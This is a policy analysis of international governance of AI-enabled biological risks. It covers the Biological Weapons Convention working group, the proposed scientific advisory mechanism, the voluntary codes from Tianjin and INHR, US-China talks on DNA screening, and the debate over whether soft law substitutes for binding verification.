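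The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran observer of BWC meetings, reports that Washington published no plan and submitted no paper to the working group. At a side event in December 2025, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, listed ways AI could help with the treaty, such as preparing yearly declarations, flagging worrying research and improving DNA synthesis screening. He said that AI might eventually support verification but did not explain how, and his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. Officials at the event also sidestepped a question about how anyone would know that such a system worked.

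In *Panelists' Recommendations*, the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson (2026) proposes starting with a trial in which states use AI to search public information and trade data for signs of a simulated violation. The trial would cost less than a mock inspection and would show how often the software raised false alarms. Nelson also wants the working group's paragraph on codes of conduct to name professionals in AI and computational biology, because the Tianjin Guidelines were written mainly for laboratory scientists. Governments would then encourage their AI companies to adopt similar codes for training and releasing biological models.

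The working group's most important proposal for AI is a science and technology advisory mechanism, which would give members regular expert advice for the first time. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would prepare findings, and a Review Group open to all members would discuss them. Temporary groups could study particular topics. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) describes an earlier trial of such a body. Nelson recommends making AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first topic, so that members do not spend another year choosing one.

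Meyer opened the August 2026 session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. But delegates spent much of that week on how the mechanism would work. Some wanted its reports to go only to the five-yearly Review Conference. The British delegate objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine the advice, according to the United Nations transcript *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. The delegates settled on annual reports to members and a compilation every five years. Annual reports are still slow for AI, but an assessment of biological AI models would be almost useless after five years.

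They did not settle who the experts should be. Niger wanted the text to guarantee fair geographical representation, not just promise to consider it. South Africa, Algeria, Thailand and others supported Niger, and only the United States declined to join them. According to a second United Nations transcript, Uganda's delegate said at the closing meeting that it would be shocking to discuss outbreaks that affect Uganda without Ugandans taking part.

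### Recommendations and talks outside the treaty

Experts can draft faster when they do not need every government's consent. INHR's recommendations came from an unofficial dialogue between people from the United States, China and other countries, including retired generals and diplomats. A working group on AI and biology began meeting in May 2024, and INHR published 20 recommendations in December 2025. Fourteen organisations, including INHR itself, endorsed them. The endorsers also include Tianjin University's biosafety centre and Johns Hopkins, which had worked together on the Guidelines, as well as St Petersburg State University, the United Service Institution of India and CECIDE, an organisation from Guinea.

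The recommendations go well beyond the Tianjin Guidelines, which they cite as a useful precedent. INHR asks governments to:

- develop standards for safety tests before developers release highly capable models, and for risk assessments before they build biological ones
- consider limiting access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data
- consider mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good practice voluntarily
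- set screening policies for makers and users of synthetic DNA and for manufacturers of benchtop machines
- name one national contact for other governments on AI and biology
- consider a scientific support mechanism for the BWC.

Much of the wording is cautious, and asking a government to "consider" a measure commits it to very little. Still, organisations in China, Russia and the United States endorsed a text that raises the possibility of regulating open models, something their governments have not managed to do together.

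| | BWC | Tianjin Guidelines | WHO framework | INHR recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | States | Scientists and research institutions | Governments, scientists, institutions, funders and publishers | Governments |
| Legal force | Binding | None | None | None |
| Duties for AI developers | None directly, though states may not use any technology to make biological weapons | None specific | None specific | Proposes safety tests, risk assessments and possible limits on open weights |
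| Check on compliance | No verification system | None | None | None |

NTI runs a similar effort, the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together specialists in AI, biology and policy from several countries. The forum produced a high-level statement on biosecurity risks. NTI (2025) scheduled a side event on the statement for BWC members and private industry during the working group's August 2025 session. Side events let outsiders present text to diplomats, but delegates don't have to respond.

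Governments have also discussed biology at AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. In a statement at Seoul the following May, ministers identified AI help with biological weapons as a possible severe risk. These statements gave companies and governments a shared description of the problem but did not oblige them to address it. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave safety less attention, and the United States and Britain did not sign its declaration.

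ChinaTalk proposes adding DNA screening to the agenda of AI talks between Washington and Beijing, arguing that it requires less trust than arms control. In arms control, a country that limits itself while its rival cheats ends up weaker, so each needs proof of what the other is doing. But a country that screens DNA orders makes itself safer whatever its rival does. Each government could therefore begin alone and show the other its results, which might build trust. China also has its own reason to act, since its AI companies publish many open models, which makes screening physical DNA more valuable.

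The argument is sound but limited, because neither country had mandatory DNA screening for all its suppliers by late 2026, so neither had much to demonstrate. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what those were. DNA screening does not appear to have come up publicly at either meeting.

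### Does soft law fill the gap or excuse it?

Supporters of voluntary texts argue that they give governments something to use while the treaty stalls. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes a role for non-governmental organisations to translate technical developments into terms that delegations can act on, and to develop practical tools for carrying out agreements. A government can copy a good idea into its own law without consensus in Geneva, and Article IV already obliges it to prevent banned activities. This defence is weaker for the Tianjin principles, which would give a legislator little to work with, than for INHR's proposal on DNA screening. That proposal identifies whom a law should cover, and a legislature could combine it with an international standard such as ISO 20688-2.

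Iran makes the opposing case most firmly. Bahreini (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali BAHREINI before the 2025 Meeting*, accepts that voluntary measures have a role but says they "cannot substitute for an effective verification and compliance mechanism", and blames the United States for blocking a binding instrument in 2001. Bush proposed a code of ethics a few months later, which supports the suspicion that states use soft law to avoid binding duties.

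But the protocol had already failed by then, and it is hard to show that codes have delayed a replacement. The working group got stuck on export controls, consensus and the scope of verification, and those disputes would remain without voluntary codes. Iran's own conduct also complicates its case, because Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in the sessions before August 2026, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft.

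Pakistan's position suggests that states can support both voluntary codes and binding verification. It sponsored the Tianjin Guidelines, but the Permanent Mission of Pakistan in Geneva's *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction* insists that confidence-building measures cannot replace a binding verification protocol. A code would not uncover a secret government programme, but it might influence a start-up that trains a protein-design model, which a protocol for checking what states do in their facilities might never cover.

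A second objection is that institutions in rich countries have too much influence over voluntary texts. INHR's list of endorsers gives this some support, since only one organisation on it is from Africa and none are from Latin America. The objection fits the Tianjin Guidelines less well, because China, Pakistan and Brazil sponsored them and the United States now wants to delete them from the draft.

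Formal negotiations give every state a veto, which no expert dialogue does, but in practice states do not take part equally in them either. In August 2026 Meyer split the talks into parallel groups to save time, and some smaller delegations told Guthrie privately that they could not follow them all. Several had only one person in the room most of the time. Even Australia asked for more time on one paragraph because its delegates could not attend every group.

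For many developing countries, access to technology matters as much as a say in the rules. Article X of the treaty commits members to share biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, but *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each state interprets for itself what this requires. A code that consists only of precautions for scientists gives these countries nothing in return. In the same set of proposals as Nelson, Geoffrey Otim calls for a BWC-aligned safety framework for AI biodesign that would set common rules on risky uses and access while ensuring that the Global South can use beneficial tools. Nelson suggests counting cloud computing and credits for secure access to AI models as assistance under Article X. Scientists in poorer countries could then use powerful models without anyone publishing the weights. But they would depend on a foreign company that could cut them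 off, which is one reason many may still prefer open models.
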